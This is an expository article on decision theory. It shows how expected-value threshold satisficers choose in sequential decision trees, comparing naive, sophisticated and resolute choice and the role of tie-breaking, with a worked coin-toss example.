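# Sophisticated choice by expected-value threshold satisficers

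## What an expected-value threshold satisficer is

A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough, whereas a maximiser accepts only the best. An expected-value threshold satisficer counts an option as good enough if its expected utility, a probability-weighted average explained below, reaches a fixed level.

Such an agent is easy to describe when it has a single choice to make, but difficulties arise when one choice leads to another. The agent applies the same threshold to the later choice, and taking an option that meets it may spoil the plan that made the earlier choice attractive. A sophisticated satisficer predicts what it will do later and chooses now based on that prediction. As a result, it can end up with a worse plan than one it could have had by committing itself at the start. Decision theorists disagree about whether such a loss shows that the agent is irrational.

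### Utilities, lotteries and trees

Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book on whether rational agents must follow expected utility theory, defines an outcome as including everything the agent cares about. So if a payoff below is 60, that number already includes any effort or regret that comes with it.

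A lottery assigns probabilities to outcomes, and a sure payoff is a lottery with one outcome. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. For example, an even chance of utility 100 or 10 has an expected utility of 50 + 5 = 55. Expected utility theory requires an agent to rank lotteries by their expected utility.

One example, with a fair coin, will serve throughout. The agent must choose between two options before the toss:

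- Option D pays 84 on heads and 9 on tails.
- Option G pays 10 on tails. On heads it gives the agent a further choice, between 100 and 60.

A decision tree is a diagram of a problem like this one. It has choice nodes, where the agent picks a branch, and chance nodes, where the coin flip determines the branch. A plan specifies a choice at every choice node the agent could reach. Three courses of action matter here: G followed by 100 (expected utility 55), G followed by 60 (35), and D (46.5). The earlier self is the agent when it picks between G and D, and the later self is the agent when it picks between 100 and 60. Both have the same utilities, but the later self knows how the coin landed.

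Separability is the condition that choice at a decision point depends only on what can still happen from there. Once the coin has come up heads, the 10 that G would have given on tails is no longer possible, so a separable agent ignores it. *Money-Pump Arguments* assumes separability for most of its argument and addresses challenges to it only near the end. The threshold satisficer is separable by construction, since at each decision point it applies its threshold anew to what can still happen.

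### The threshold rule

The threshold, t, is 50 in the example. An option is acceptable if its expected utility is at least t, given what the agent knows when choosing. If any options are acceptable, the agent may take any of those but no others. A sure 49 is therefore unacceptable, while a sure 50, a sure 100 and the even chance of 100 or 10 are all acceptable. The rule does not rank the acceptable options against each other.

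Stuart Armstrong's post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes an expected-value threshold satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, which is satisfied once it is 90 per cent sure of having built ten. Several commenters on the post shifted from discussing that agent to discussing similar ones. The differences are easy to miss, and most of what follows depends on them.

A similar agent maximises a capped utility. It counts every payoff above t as exactly t, so it maximises E[min(U, t)], where U is utility and E is expectation. The threshold satisficer instead calculates E[U] and then compares it with t. A commenter under Armstrong's post illustrated the difference with a gamble that has a 1 in 10^100 chance of yielding 10^101 paperclips. The expected value is ten paperclips, so a satisficer with a threshold of nine accepts the gamble, but an agent that caps utility at nine values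 it at almost nothing.

Another similar rule maximises the probability of reaching t, regardless of how far the outcome overshoots or falls short. The table compares both rules with the threshold rule for four options and t = 50.

| Option | Expected utility | Acceptable? | Expected capped utility | Chance of 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 50 | 50 | yes | 50 | 100% |
| Sure 49 | 49 | no | 49 | 0% |
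| 100 or 10, even chances | 55 | yes | 30 | 50% |
| 60 with a 70% chance, otherwise 0 | 42 | no | 35 | 70% |

Without the sure 50, the three agents choose differently. The threshold satisficer takes the even chance of 100 or 10, which is the only acceptable option left. The capped maximiser takes the sure 49. The agent that maximises its chance of reaching 50 takes the gamble on 60.

Unlike the threshold satisficer, these two agents are ordinary expected utility maximisers with unusual utility functions. One function goes flat at t, and the other jumps from 0 to 1 there. Neither agent can have the problem described in the rest of this section, because that problem comes from applying a threshold to an average.

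Writers on learning agents also distinguish an option's average reward from the agent's confidence about it. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) studies an agent that tries options without knowing their average rewards. It defines satisfaction as an expected reward above a threshold. A separate requirement, sufficiency, sets how confident the agent wants to be that its choice's expected reward is above that threshold. In the coin example the agent knows every probability, so only the threshold on the average applies.

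An agent could also aim for an expected value of exactly t. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, cite decision transformers as a design that aims for an expected return equal to a set value. Given the last three options in the table, an agent aiming for exactly 50 could take the even chance of 100 or 10 with probability 1/6 and the sure 49 otherwise, for an expected value of 50. For the threshold satisficer, this mixture is no better than the even chance of 100 or 10 alone, which has an expected value of 55.

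The agents that Dima and colleagues themselves construct have a more flexible goal: the expected total must fall within a given set. If the set runs from 50 up to the highest attainable value, this goal initially matches the threshold rule. The two then differ because the algorithm stores the goal and revises it at every step, so that meeting the revised goals guarantees meeting the original one. Applied to option G, a scheme of this kind would turn "at least 50" into "at least 90" after heads, because an even chance of 90 or 10 has an expected value of exactly 50. A payoff of 60 would then fail, but the threshold satisficer would accept it because it stores no revised goal and still compares 60 with 50.

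The word "satisficing" goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who had a somewhat different agent in mind. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon wanted to model people who cannot survey all their options or attach probabilities to all the consequences. His example is a homeowner who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price, receives offers one at a time, and takes the first satisfactory one. Simon answers the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000 by saying that the seller may never have both offers at the same time.

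Simon's satisficing is a rule for ending a search, whereas the threshold satisficer knows the whole tree and has nothing to search for. The two also treat risk differently. Simon's basic procedure looks for an alternative whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. At a level of 50, an even chance of 100 or 10 fails that test because 10 is too low, but it passes the threshold satisficer's test because its expected value is 55. Simon's aspiration level also rises when satisfactory alternatives are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, while the threshold t is fixed.

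### When no option reaches the threshold

A fixed t doesn't determine what the agent does when every option falls below it. If the only options are a lottery worth 46.5 and another worth 35, and t is higher than both, neither is acceptable, but the agent still has to do something.

Some formal treatments define the threshold so that at least one option always meets it. Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, lets the threshold vary with the menu of options but never exceed the highest utility on the menu. Maximising is the special case in which the threshold equals that highest utility. Simon's falling aspiration level has a similar effect in the long run, and his agent can also search for more alternatives. Neither remedy is available when t and the options are fixed, so the threshold rule needs a supplement, and there are two natural ones.

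Under the maximise-when-short rule, the agent takes the option with the highest expected utility whenever no option reaches t. In the example above, it takes the lottery worth 46.5. Together with the threshold, this rule amounts to ranking options by min(E[U], t), so all options that reach t tie. A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed this ranking for the paperclip case, with a value of 9 for any option that yields at least nine paperclips on average and the average itself for anything less.

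Under the indifferent-when-short rule, the agent may take any option when none reaches t. It ranks options only as acceptable or unacceptable, so 46.5 ties with 35 and with 0. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) formulates a closely related rule, policy satisficing, for a learning agent, which picks an action at random if every action's mean reward is below the aspiration level. Unlike the agent in the coin example, the learning agent has a reason to do this, because trying actions at random helps it find out what they yield. When some actions reach the aspiration level, the learning agent takes the one with the highest estimate, whereas a threshold satisficer could take any option that reaches t.

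The choice between these supplements matters only when no option is acceptable. This can happen when an agent looks ahead and finds that none of the plans it will actually carry out reaches 50. A maximise-when-short agent then cares how far each plan falls short, while an indifferent-when-short agent does not.

### A tie that becomes a strict preference

A threshold satisficer satisfies three of the four standard axioms of expected utility theory. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two options, and transitivity requires that if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z. Both hold because each rule ranks options by a single number. Continuity requires that whenever X beats Y and Y beats Z, some mixture of X and Z beats Y and another loses to it. The maximise-when-short rule meets this requirement because its ranking rises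 continuously with expected utility up to t and then stays level. The indifferent-when-short rule meets it trivially because it has only two levels, so it never ranks three options in strict order.

The fourth is the independence axiom, which requires that two options keep their ranking when each is mixed with the same third option in the same proportion. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, motivates it with a coin toss between two holiday trips. If you prefer a trip with spending money to the same trip without it, you should also prefer the toss in which that trip comes with the money, because the other trip is the same in both tosses and should not affect your preference.

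With t = 50, the threshold satisficer violates the axiom. A sure 100 and a sure 60 both reach 50, so they are equally acceptable. If each is mixed half and half with 10, the mixture containing 100 is worth 55 and the mixture containing 60 is worth 35, so only the first is acceptable. The original options tied, but the mixtures do not, even though the same thing was added to both. This result does not depend on the supplementary rule. Ranking by min(E[U], t) gives the mixtures scores of 50 and 35, and the two-level ranking also places the first above the second because only the first is acceptable.

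The reason is the 40-unit difference between 100 and 60. When both payoffs are certain, both exceed the threshold of 50, so the difference doesn't affect the choice. Mixing each payoff with 10 lowers the expected value, and the extra 40 units then keep the mixture with 100 above 50, while the mixture with 60 falls below it.

How much surplus a mixture needs follows from the definitions. Let p be the probability of receiving the acceptable payoff and z the payoff otherwise, with z below t. The mixture reaches the threshold only if the acceptable payoff is at least

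t + (t − z)(1 − p)/p.

For p = ½ and z = 10 this comes to 50 + 40 = 90. If one acceptable payoff is at or above 90 and another is below it, the agent is indifferent between them when they are sure, but prefers the higher one when each is mixed with 10 on a coin toss. A maximise-when-short agent also prefers the mixture with the higher payoff when both payoffs are below 90. For example, sure payoffs of 80 and 60 give mixtures worth 45 and 35, and this agent prefers the 45 because it falls less far short of the threshold. An indifferent-when-short agent regards both mixtures as unacceptable and remains indifferent. If z is at least t, both kinds of agent remain indifferent, because a mixture of acceptable payoffs is always acceptable.

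"Tie" here means that the agent may choose either option. The utility of 100 is still greater than that of 60, and an outside observer who shares the agent's utilities would want it to take the 100, but the threshold rule does not require it to.

Gustafsson sorts violations of independence into seven kinds, four of which involve options that the agent cannot compare. An agent with a complete ranking can commit only the other three. When two options are each mixed with the same third option, a preference between them may reverse, a strict preference may become a tie, or a tie may become a strict preference.

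A threshold satisficer never reverses a preference. If it strictly prefers A to B, then A has the higher expected utility, and any mixture containing A has higher expected utility than the matching mixture containing B. Neither rule ranks the option with the higher expected utility below the other, so the agent never prefers the mixture containing B. For the same reason, it does not have the preferences in the Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes, the best-known challenges to independence, in which people switch from one gamble to another when an outcome common to both changes.

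Under the maximise-when-short rule, mixing two options with a third can turn a strict preference between them into a tie. The agent prefers a sure 40 to a sure 20, but if each is mixed half and half with 100, the expected values are 70 and 60, and it accepts either. This does no harm over time, because if the agent later has to choose between 40 and 20, it takes the 40, and it was already content with either outcome when it chose the mixture.

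The harm comes from ties that become strict preferences when the tied options are mixed. Gustafsson traces a version of the axiom that rules this out to 1950 papers by Jacob Marschak and John Nash. Under this version, if two options are equally preferred, so are their matching mixtures. Option G in the coin example contains such a tie. Before the toss, the agent compares mixtures. The plan to take 100 after heads is worth 55, which is above the threshold of 50, and the plan to take 60 is worth 35, which is below it. After heads, the later self chooses between the sure payoffs. Both are above 50, so the threshold gives it no reason to take the 100 that the earlier self was counting on.

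## How a sophisticated satisficer plans by backward induction

In the 1950s, economists began to study conflicts between the earlier and later selves of people whose preferences change over time. The three main ways of handling such conflicts come from that work and from philosophers and economists who extended it to risk.

### From changing tastes to fixed preferences

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) asked whether a person who chooses the best plan for future spending will still follow it later if nothing unexpected happens. In his model, which leaves out risk, the person gives less weight to satisfactions the further they are from the present.

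Suppose in 1956 this person decides how to divide some money between 1957 and 1958. Both years are in the future and may count almost equally. When 1957 arrives, a person who gives the present extra weight will want to spend more that year than the plan allows. Strotz proved that people confirm their earlier plans at every later date only if they discount the future at a constant rate. Under a constant rate, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

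People who overlook the conflict keep abandoning their plans, and Strotz calls them spendthrifts. Those who notice it can precommit by removing a later option or attaching a penalty to it. Strotz's examples include savings clubs with poor returns and his own decision to spread his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. If people cannot bind themselves, they can use consistent planning, which means looking for "the best plan among those that [they] will actually follow".

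Consistent planning later became known as sophisticated choice. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, traces the name to a 1976 paper by the economist Peter Hammond, who extended the problem beyond consumption. Hammond's example is a potential addict deciding whether to try a drug. The best outcome is to take it for a while and then stop, the next best is never to start, and the worst is addiction. But anyone who starts will come to prefer continuing to stopping. A naive person starts, expecting to stop, and becomes an addict, while a sophisticated person foresees that they would not stop and so never starts. For Hammond, the problem was that preferences between the same options had reversed, whether the passage of time or the person's own earlier choice caused the change.

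Hammond's 1976 example involves no risk. Under risk, the same conflict can arise in an agent whose tastes never change. Lotito illustrates this with a problem that the philosopher Edward McClennen adapted from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. An agent prefers a sure $2,400 to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but prefers a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. These preferences violate the independence axiom, because the second pair of options is the first pair with a 66 per cent chance of nothing mixed into each. Now suppose the agent gets to choose between the first pair only if it gets through a draw, which it has a 34 per cent chance of doing. Before the draw, it plans to gamble on the $2,500, but after getting through, it prefers the sure $2,400. Shefrin (2025), in a survey of changing utility functions, uses "dynamic inconsistency" for both procrastination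 and abandoning a contingency plan about risk.

The threshold satisficer's conflict also comes from risk. But the addict and McClennen's agent strictly prefer to abandon the plan, whereas the satisficer's later self merely has no objection to abandoning it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* discusses a closer parallel from the philosopher John Broome. God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. Broome assumes that obeying God and saving Isaac are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Abraham may therefore reasonably set out for the mountain and, at its foot, reasonably turn back. Although each choice is permissible when he makes it, together they lead to a worse result than staying at home, because the journey damages the trust between father and son.

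A naive satisficer can end up in the same position as Abraham. It may choose G and then, after heads, choose 60, even though G followed by 60 was worth only 35 at the start, less than option D. The satisficer's later options are tied, while Abraham's are incommensurable, but both are free to take the continuation that spoils the plan.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Strotz and Hammond compared naive choice, which they called myopic, with sophisticated choice. McClennen added resolute choice in 1990. As Lotito presents them, McClennen's definitions start from the plans an agent judges acceptable by whatever standard it uses, so they apply to a threshold agent as well as a maximiser.

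- **Naive choice:** the agent picks a plan that looks acceptable now, without predicting whether its later self will follow it.
- **Sophisticated choice:** the agent predicts its later choices first, then chooses among the plans it will carry out.
- **Resolute choice:** the agent chooses a plan at the start and carries it out, even where a fresh choice would allow or favour something else.

In Hammond's example, a resolute person would start and then stop as planned, despite preferring by then to continue.

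McClennen distinguishes these agents by which conditions on rational choice they give up. The naive agent gives up dynamic consistency, the requirement that later choices follow the adopted plan. The resolute agent gives up separability. After heads, it takes the 100 because it planned to, although it would accept either payoff if the choice between 100 and 60 were a new problem. The sophisticated agent keeps both conditions but values a plan differently depending on how the plan would be carried out. It accepts "G, then 100 if heads" as a single irrevocable choice but may refuse G when the later choice is left open.

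Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, instead classifies the sophisticated agent as violating dynamic consistency. Etchart-Vincent defines consistency by comparing the agent's behaviour with the plan it would choose if it had to fix all its choices at the start, whereas McClennen uses the plan the agent actually adopts. A sophisticated agent that takes D is inconsistent by Etchart-Vincent's definition, because it would have chosen G followed by 100 at the start, but consistent by McClennen's, because it adopts D and keeps to it.

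Precommitment can produce the same result as resolute choice, but it needs an extra option. In the coin example, that option would be a version of G without the 60, worth 55. For a maximise-when-short agent that expected to take the 60, the alternative is D, worth 46.5, so it would give up almost 8.5 units of utility to get this version. A resolute agent does not need it, because it declines the 60 after heads even though the 60 is still available.

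### Successive selves as players in a game

Strotz described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals" and compared the person to a family of brothers. The oldest brother controls the income from an estate, and everyone knows he will die next and control will pass to a brother with different priorities. He can put the money in an irrevocable trust, or favour the brothers he cares about most while he is still in charge.

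Karni and Safra treated such selves as players in a game in *Behaviorally consistent optimal stopping rules* (1990) and in earlier work on auctions. As Lotito describes their model, a separate player makes the choice at each decision point. Sophisticated choice is then a subgame perfect equilibrium, which means that at every decision point, including those the game never reaches, the player does the best it can given what the later players will do. An agent that takes D never has to choose between 100 and 60, but it takes D because of what it would choose if it had to.

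One of Karni and Safra's examples has the same structure as the coin example. The agent can leave at once with a fixed lottery, or continue to a fair coin, one side of which leads to a further choice. Karni and Safra treat the agent at each choice as a separate player. The agent's preferences violate independence, so the first player wants the second to take an option that the second will reject. The only equilibrium is to leave at once, and Karni and Safra call it "self-deceiving" to continue in the hope that the second player will take that option.

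Karni and Safra's 1990 paper applies this approach to a searcher who sees a limited number of offers and cannot return to one after rejecting it. If the searcher never ranks a mixture of two lotteries above the better of the two, the optimal rule is to accept any offer above a certain level. Simon's homeowner follows a similar rule but starts with an acceptable price, whereas Karni and Safra derive the searcher's level from its preferences and its predictions about its own later choices.

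Some economists object to dividing a person into players, because economics normally treats the individual as the agent. Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, discusses this objection and defines sophistication without separate selves, using the agent's initial ranking of whole decision trees. In the coin example, suppose that before the toss the agent would like the 60 to be removed from G, but would not mind if the 100 were removed. If the agent is sophisticated, we can infer from this ranking that it expects to take the 60.

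### The procedure for a threshold agent

A sophisticated agent finds its plan by backward induction, which means solving the last decisions first and working back to the start. For a threshold agent, the procedure has six steps:

1. Go to the choice nodes that have no further choices after them, and calculate the expected utility of each branch there.
2. Find the branches that reach t. If none does, apply the maximise-when-short or indifferent-when-short rule to find the branches the later self may take.
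3. Predict which of these branches the later self will take.
4. Replace the choice node with the expected utility of the predicted branch.
5. At each chance node whose branches all have values, average those values, weighting each by its probability.
6. Repeat these steps on the smaller tree until only the first choice remains, then apply the threshold rule to that choice.

At a chance node n, the value V(n) is the sum of the branches' values, each multiplied by that branch's probability. At a choice node, V(n) is the value of the branch the agent predicts it will take. A maximiser uses the same procedure, except that V(n) at a choice node is always the value of the best branch, so it can skip the prediction. A threshold agent cannot skip it, because branches with very different values may all be acceptable.

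In step 4 the agent must carry back the full expected utility of the predicted branch, even if it is far above t. The later self treats all acceptable branches alike, but if the agent therefore recorded each of them as 50, G would be worth (50 + 10)/2 = 30 and D (50 + 9)/2 = 29.5. The agent would then choose G whatever it expected to do after heads, as an agent that maximises capped utility does.

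### Solving the coin example

The last choice in the coin example comes after G and heads, where the later self can take 100 or 60. Both are above 50, so it accepts either. If the agent predicts that it will take 60, the choice node is worth 60 and G is worth (60 + 10)/2 = 35. D leads to no further choice and is worth (84 + 9)/2 = 46.5.

Neither option reaches 50. A maximise-when-short agent takes D, which has the higher expected utility. An indifferent-when-short agent may take either D or G, and if it takes G, its plan is worth only 35.

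If the agent instead predicts 100, G is worth (100 + 10)/2 = 55. G is then the only acceptable option, and both kinds of agent take it.

A resolute agent compares the three complete plans, which are worth 55, 46.5 and 35. Only the plan of choosing G and then taking the 100 meets the threshold of 50, so the agent chooses G and takes the 100 if the coin lands heads. A naive agent also chooses G because of that plan, but after heads it applies the threshold again and may take either payoff.

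| Agent | First choice | Choice after heads | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | G | 100 | 55 |
| Naive | G | 100 or 60 | 55 or 35 |
| Sophisticated, predicts 100 | G | 100 | 55 |
| Sophisticated, predicts 60, maximise-when-short | D | none | 46.5 |
| Sophisticated, predicts 60, indifferent-when-short | D or G | none after D, 60 after G | 46.5 or 35 |

The sophisticated agent that takes D has calculated correctly. It would rather have G followed by 100, but it has ruled that plan out because it expects to take the 60 after G. Etchart-Vincent calls sophisticated choice a second-best procedure because an agent that discards the plans it will not follow may discard the best one. In return, a maximise-when-short agent avoids G followed by 60, which is worth 11.5 less than D.

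A naive agent can do better than a sophisticated one if its later self happens to take the 100. Economists have found similar results for other agents. Lotito cites Paul Grout's 1982 paper on changing tastes and Valentino Dardanoni's 1990 paper on fixed preferences under risk, which both describe cases where naive choice leads to a better outcome than sophisticated choice, even when the comparison takes every self's preferences into account.

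In a longer tree, a prediction about the last choice can affect decisions several steps earlier. Suppose a maximise-when-short agent can take a sure 48 before it has to choose between G and D. If it predicts 60 after heads, it expects to choose D, so going on is worth 46.5. Neither 46.5 nor 48 is acceptable, so the agent takes the 48 because it is higher. If it instead predicts 100, going on is worth 55, which is acceptable, so it goes on.

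### Why a maximiser never faces this split

In the coin example, an expected utility maximiser would have the same preference before and after the toss. If it takes a payoff of x after heads, G is worth x/2 + 5 before the toss. A higher x makes the whole plan better, so the maximiser prefers G followed by 100 to G followed by 60 at the start, and it prefers 100 to 60 after heads for the same reason.

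The same reasoning applies to any tree. Suppose the agent has probability p of reaching a certain choice node, and the rest of its plan contributes a fixed amount r to its expected utility. A continuation worth x at that node makes the whole plan worth px + r. Multiplying by a positive p and adding r does not change the order of the continuations, so the agent can pick the best continuation at each final node, work backwards, and arrive at the best plan overall. Etchart-Vincent notes that even a naive maximiser, choosing afresh at each node, always continues its original plan. Ties cause no problem either, because two continuations that tie for a maximiser have the same expected utility, and so do the plans that contain them.

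The satisficer finds an option acceptable if and only if its expected utility is at least 50. Before the toss, G meets this threshold only if it pays at least 90 after heads, but once the coin has landed heads, a payoff of 50 is enough. Since G pays 60 after heads, it is unacceptable before the toss but becomes acceptable if the coin lands heads.

Siniscalchi describes a similar split in an agent that does not know all the probabilities. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are amber and the rest are blue or green in unknown proportions. The agent can take a safe option that pays 1 if the ball drawn is green and ½ otherwise. It can instead take a bet that also pays 1 if the ball is green. If the ball is not green, the agent learns this and then bets on amber or blue, winning 1 if it is right and nothing otherwise.

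A maximiser with definite probabilities prefers the same colour before and after it learns that the ball is not green. Siniscalchi's agent judges each option by its expected value under the worst possible mix of balls. At the start, planning to bet on blue is worth ⅔, because 60 of the 90 balls are blue or green whatever the mix. Planning to bet on amber is worth ⅓, because there might be no green balls, and the safe option is worth ½. Once the agent learns that the ball is not green, it prefers amber, because there might be no blue balls. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would bet on amber, so it takes the safe option, even though it would rather commit to blue.

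The three plans rank in the same order as 55, 46.5 and 35 in the coin example. But the agent with the urn strictly prefers amber when the time comes, so its preferences determine what it should predict. The satisficer will later find both 100 and 60 acceptable, so it cannot predict from its threshold which one it will take.

Siniscalchi treats ties separately for this kind of reason. His sophistication axiom doesn't restrict cases with several optimal continuations, and he needs a further axiom about ties to derive Strotz's consistent planning. For a threshold satisficer, all payoffs of 50 or more are tied in this way. The agent chose D because it predicted 60, but it could have predicted 100 from the same threshold and payoffs, so they don't explain why it predicted 60.

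## How the later self chooses among acceptable options

After heads, the later self takes the 100 or the 60 depending on how it breaks ties between options it finds equally acceptable. Tie-breaking therefore determines option G's value before the toss and whether sophisticated choice makes the agent worse off.

### The value of option G

Let q be the probability that the later self takes the 100. The choice after heads is then worth 100q + 60(1 − q), or 60 + 40q. Since the coin is fair and tails pays 10, G is worth

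½(60 + 40q) + ½ × 10 = 35 + 20q.

D is worth 46.5 whatever q is, because it leads to no further choice. G is worth more than D when q exceeds 0.575, and it meets the threshold of 50 when q is at least 0.75.

| Chance of taking the 100 (q) | Value of G | Maximise-when-short agent | Indifferent-when-short agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.575 | 35 to 46.5 | D | D or G |
| Between 0.575 and 0.75 | 46.5 to 50 | G | D or G |
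| 0.75 or more | 50 to 55 | G | G |

In the middle row neither option is acceptable. The maximise-when-short agent takes G there because G falls less far short than D.

Tie-breaking is favourable if the later self takes whichever acceptable option the earlier self prefers. Then q is 1, and both kinds of agent choose G. It is adverse if the later self takes the acceptable option the earlier self least wants. Then q is 0, and a maximise-when-short agent chooses D. The later self need not intend either result. If it habitually takes the last option on a list, tie-breaking is adverse when the 60 comes last and favourable when the 100 does.

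If the later self picks at random, with equal chances, q is ½ and G is worth 45. A maximise-when-short agent then takes D, which is worth only 1.5 more, but this result depends on how the agent counts its options. Suppose it can collect the 100 either in cash or by bank transfer, and the 60 only in cash. Picking among these three options with equal probability raises q to ⅔ and the value of G to about 48.3, so the agent takes G. With three ways of collecting the 100 and one of collecting the 60, q is ¾ and G is worth exactly 50. The payoffs are the same in all these cases, so a rule of picking at random must also specify what counts as a single option.

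A sophisticated agent does not need to know its tie-breaking rule if it can assign probabilities to the possible rules. For example, if it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its later self breaks ties favourably and a 40 per cent chance that it picks at random, q is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. G is then worth 51, which is acceptable.

A naive agent takes G whatever q is, so its expected utility is 35 + 20q. A sophisticated maximise-when-short agent that knows q gets the larger of that amount and 46.5. In the coin example, then, predicting correctly never lowers this agent's expected utility, but the agent cannot get the 55 when q is low.

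### Two equilibria

In Karni and Safra's game between successive selves, the second player strictly prefers the option that the first player does not want, so the game has only one equilibrium. In the satisficer's game, the second player is indifferent between the options, and there is more than one equilibrium.

If the second player will take the 100, the first player's best reply is G, because G is then worth 55 and D is unacceptable. The second player cannot improve on the 100, since no option is better than acceptable. G followed by 100 is therefore a subgame perfect equilibrium.

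If the second player will take the 60, a maximise-when-short first player chooses D, because its expected value of 46.5 exceeds G's 35. The second player still cannot improve on its choice, because the 60 is as acceptable as the 100. It is therefore also a subgame perfect equilibrium for the first player to choose D and the second to be disposed to take the 60 after G and heads. An indifferent-when-short agent has a further equilibrium, G followed by 60, because its first player ranks 35 and 46.5 equally.

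Requiring each self to choose correctly given what the others do therefore does not determine whether the agent takes G or D. But the selves do not conflict over which equilibrium to be in. The first self strictly prefers the one with G and 100, and the second is content with either. If they were two people who could talk beforehand, the first would ask for the 100 and the second would have no reason to refuse.

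A mistaken prediction can also last indefinitely. An agent that expects to take the 100 chooses G, and about half the time the coin lands heads and it finds out whether it was right. An agent that expects to take the 60 chooses D and never faces the choice, so even if it would have taken the 100, it gets no evidence of that however many times it plays the game.

### Consistent planning

Strotz's advice to choose the best plan one will actually follow is ambiguous when the later self is indifferent, because the agent might follow any of several plans. Siniscalchi removes the ambiguity by defining consistent planning as backward induction in which preferences at the decision point immediately before a tie settle the tie.

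The procedure starts at the end of the tree and works backward. At each decision point, the agent forms plans from the continuations it kept at later points. It keeps every plan that it ranks at least as high as all the others, and passes all of these back. In the six-step procedure described earlier, the agent instead predicted a single branch and passed back its value.

In the coin example, both 100 and 60 remain options after heads, so the earlier self can choose among all three plans. Consistent planning selects G followed by 100 because only that plan is acceptable.

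Siniscalchi illustrates the rule with a variant of the urn problem. The safe option and the bet, with its later guess between amber and blue, are unchanged, but the agent now thinks that between 1 and 30 of the 90 balls are amber and between 2 and 15 are blue. It still judges each option by its worst case.

Once the agent learns that the ball is not green, its two guesses tie. Guessing amber has a 1/16 chance of winning in its worst case (1 amber ball and 15 blue), and so does guessing blue (2 blue balls and 30 amber). Before the draw, however, planning to guess amber is worth 5/6, the safe option is worth 3/4, and planning to guess blue is worth 2/3. The agent therefore has the same problem as the satisficer, because it would refuse the bet if it expected to guess blue, but later it will be indifferent between the two colours. Under consistent planning, it takes the bet and guesses amber.

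If the self immediately before a tie is also indifferent, it passes the tied plans back to the self before it. Suppose a satisficer faces two coin tosses. Tails on the first toss pays 30. After heads, the agent can stop and take 40 or go on to the second toss, where tails pays 50 and heads gives the choice between 100 and 60. For the self that decides whether to go on, going on is worth 75 if the agent will later take the 100 and 55 if it will take the 60. Both values are acceptable, so this self passes both plans back. At the start, the plan with the 100 is worth 52.5 and the plan with the 60 is worth 42.5, so the first self keeps only the plan with the 100.

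Siniscalchi states the assumption behind this rule as a separate axiom, Weak Commitment. It applies when the agent will be indifferent among all the actions open to it at the next decision points. Under the axiom, the agent values its present situation as if it could commit now to any of those actions. In the coin example, it would value the choice between G and D as if it could also choose a version of G with only the 100 or one with only the 60, though the tree contains neither. Siniscalchi, crediting a referee, describes the axiom as "optimistic" about the agent's ability to carry out the plans it prefers.

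A satisficer that takes D because it expects to take the 60 violates Weak Commitment, but it doesn't violate Siniscalchi's Sophistication axiom, which only requires the agent to ignore future options that it will strictly reject. An agent can therefore be sophisticated without expecting its later self to break ties in its favor. To derive consistent planning, Siniscalchi adds a third axiom, under which inferior options at the present decision point neither help nor harm the agent.

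Siniscalchi also considers a stronger version of the Sophistication axiom that covers ties, requiring the agent to be indifferent to losing any future option that is no better than the ones that remain. For the satisficer, this leads to a contradiction. After heads, the 100 and the 60 tie, so removing either from G should make no difference. Before the toss, G with only the 100 would then tie with G with only the 60, but the first is worth 55 and the second 35. Siniscalchi rejects the stronger axiom because it turns later ties into earlier ties and, under broad conditions, rules out dynamic inconsistency.

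### Why favourable ties remove the loss

Favourable tie-breaking solves the satisficer's problem in every finite tree where the satisficer knows the probabilities and no branch has probability zero. This follows from the definitions of the threshold rule and its two supplements.

For any choice node n, let M(n) be the highest expected utility that any plan can achieve from n onwards. Let the best plan be one that takes a branch leading to M(n) at every choice node, as a maximiser's plan would. The proof works backwards:

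1. At a choice node with no further choices after it, the best plan's branch is worth M(n). If M(n) is at least t, the branch is acceptable. If M(n) is below t, no branch is acceptable, and the best plan's branch is the highest or tied for highest. The maximise-when-short rule then allows it, and the indifferent-when-short rule allows every branch.
2. At an earlier choice node, suppose the best plan has survived at all later nodes. If the later selves follow it, its branch at this node is worth M(n). No other branch can be worth more, whatever the later selves do there. The agent may therefore take the best plan's branch for the same reasons as in step 1.
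3. Repeating step 2 leads back to the first choice. The best plan is still available there, with the highest expected utility of any plan in the tree.

If the best plan's expected utility reaches t at the start, at least one surviving plan is acceptable, and the first self will choose an acceptable one. If it doesn't, a maximise-when-short agent chooses a plan with the highest possible expected utility, while an indifferent-when-short agent ranks all plans equally. In each case, if later selves break ties in the first self's favour, a sophisticated agent does as well by its own ranking as a resolute agent that can choose any plan at the start.

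A sophisticated satisficer can do as well by its own ranking without getting the highest expected utility. Given plans worth 55 and 51, it may choose the one worth 51, but so may a resolute satisficer, because both plans are acceptable.

The proof works because a threshold satisficer never strictly prefers an option with lower expected utility, at any point in the tree. It requires the earlier and later selves to have the same utilities. If the agent came to value the 100 outcome at only 45 after the coin landed heads, it would reject that outcome and take the 60. Hammond's addict also comes to value outcomes differently over time, which creates the same kind of problem.

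The later self must also update its probabilities correctly. Suppose an even chance of 200 or 0 replaces the sure 100. The gamble's expected utility is still 100, but a later self that mistakenly puts the chance of 200 at one in five will value it at 40 and take the 60.

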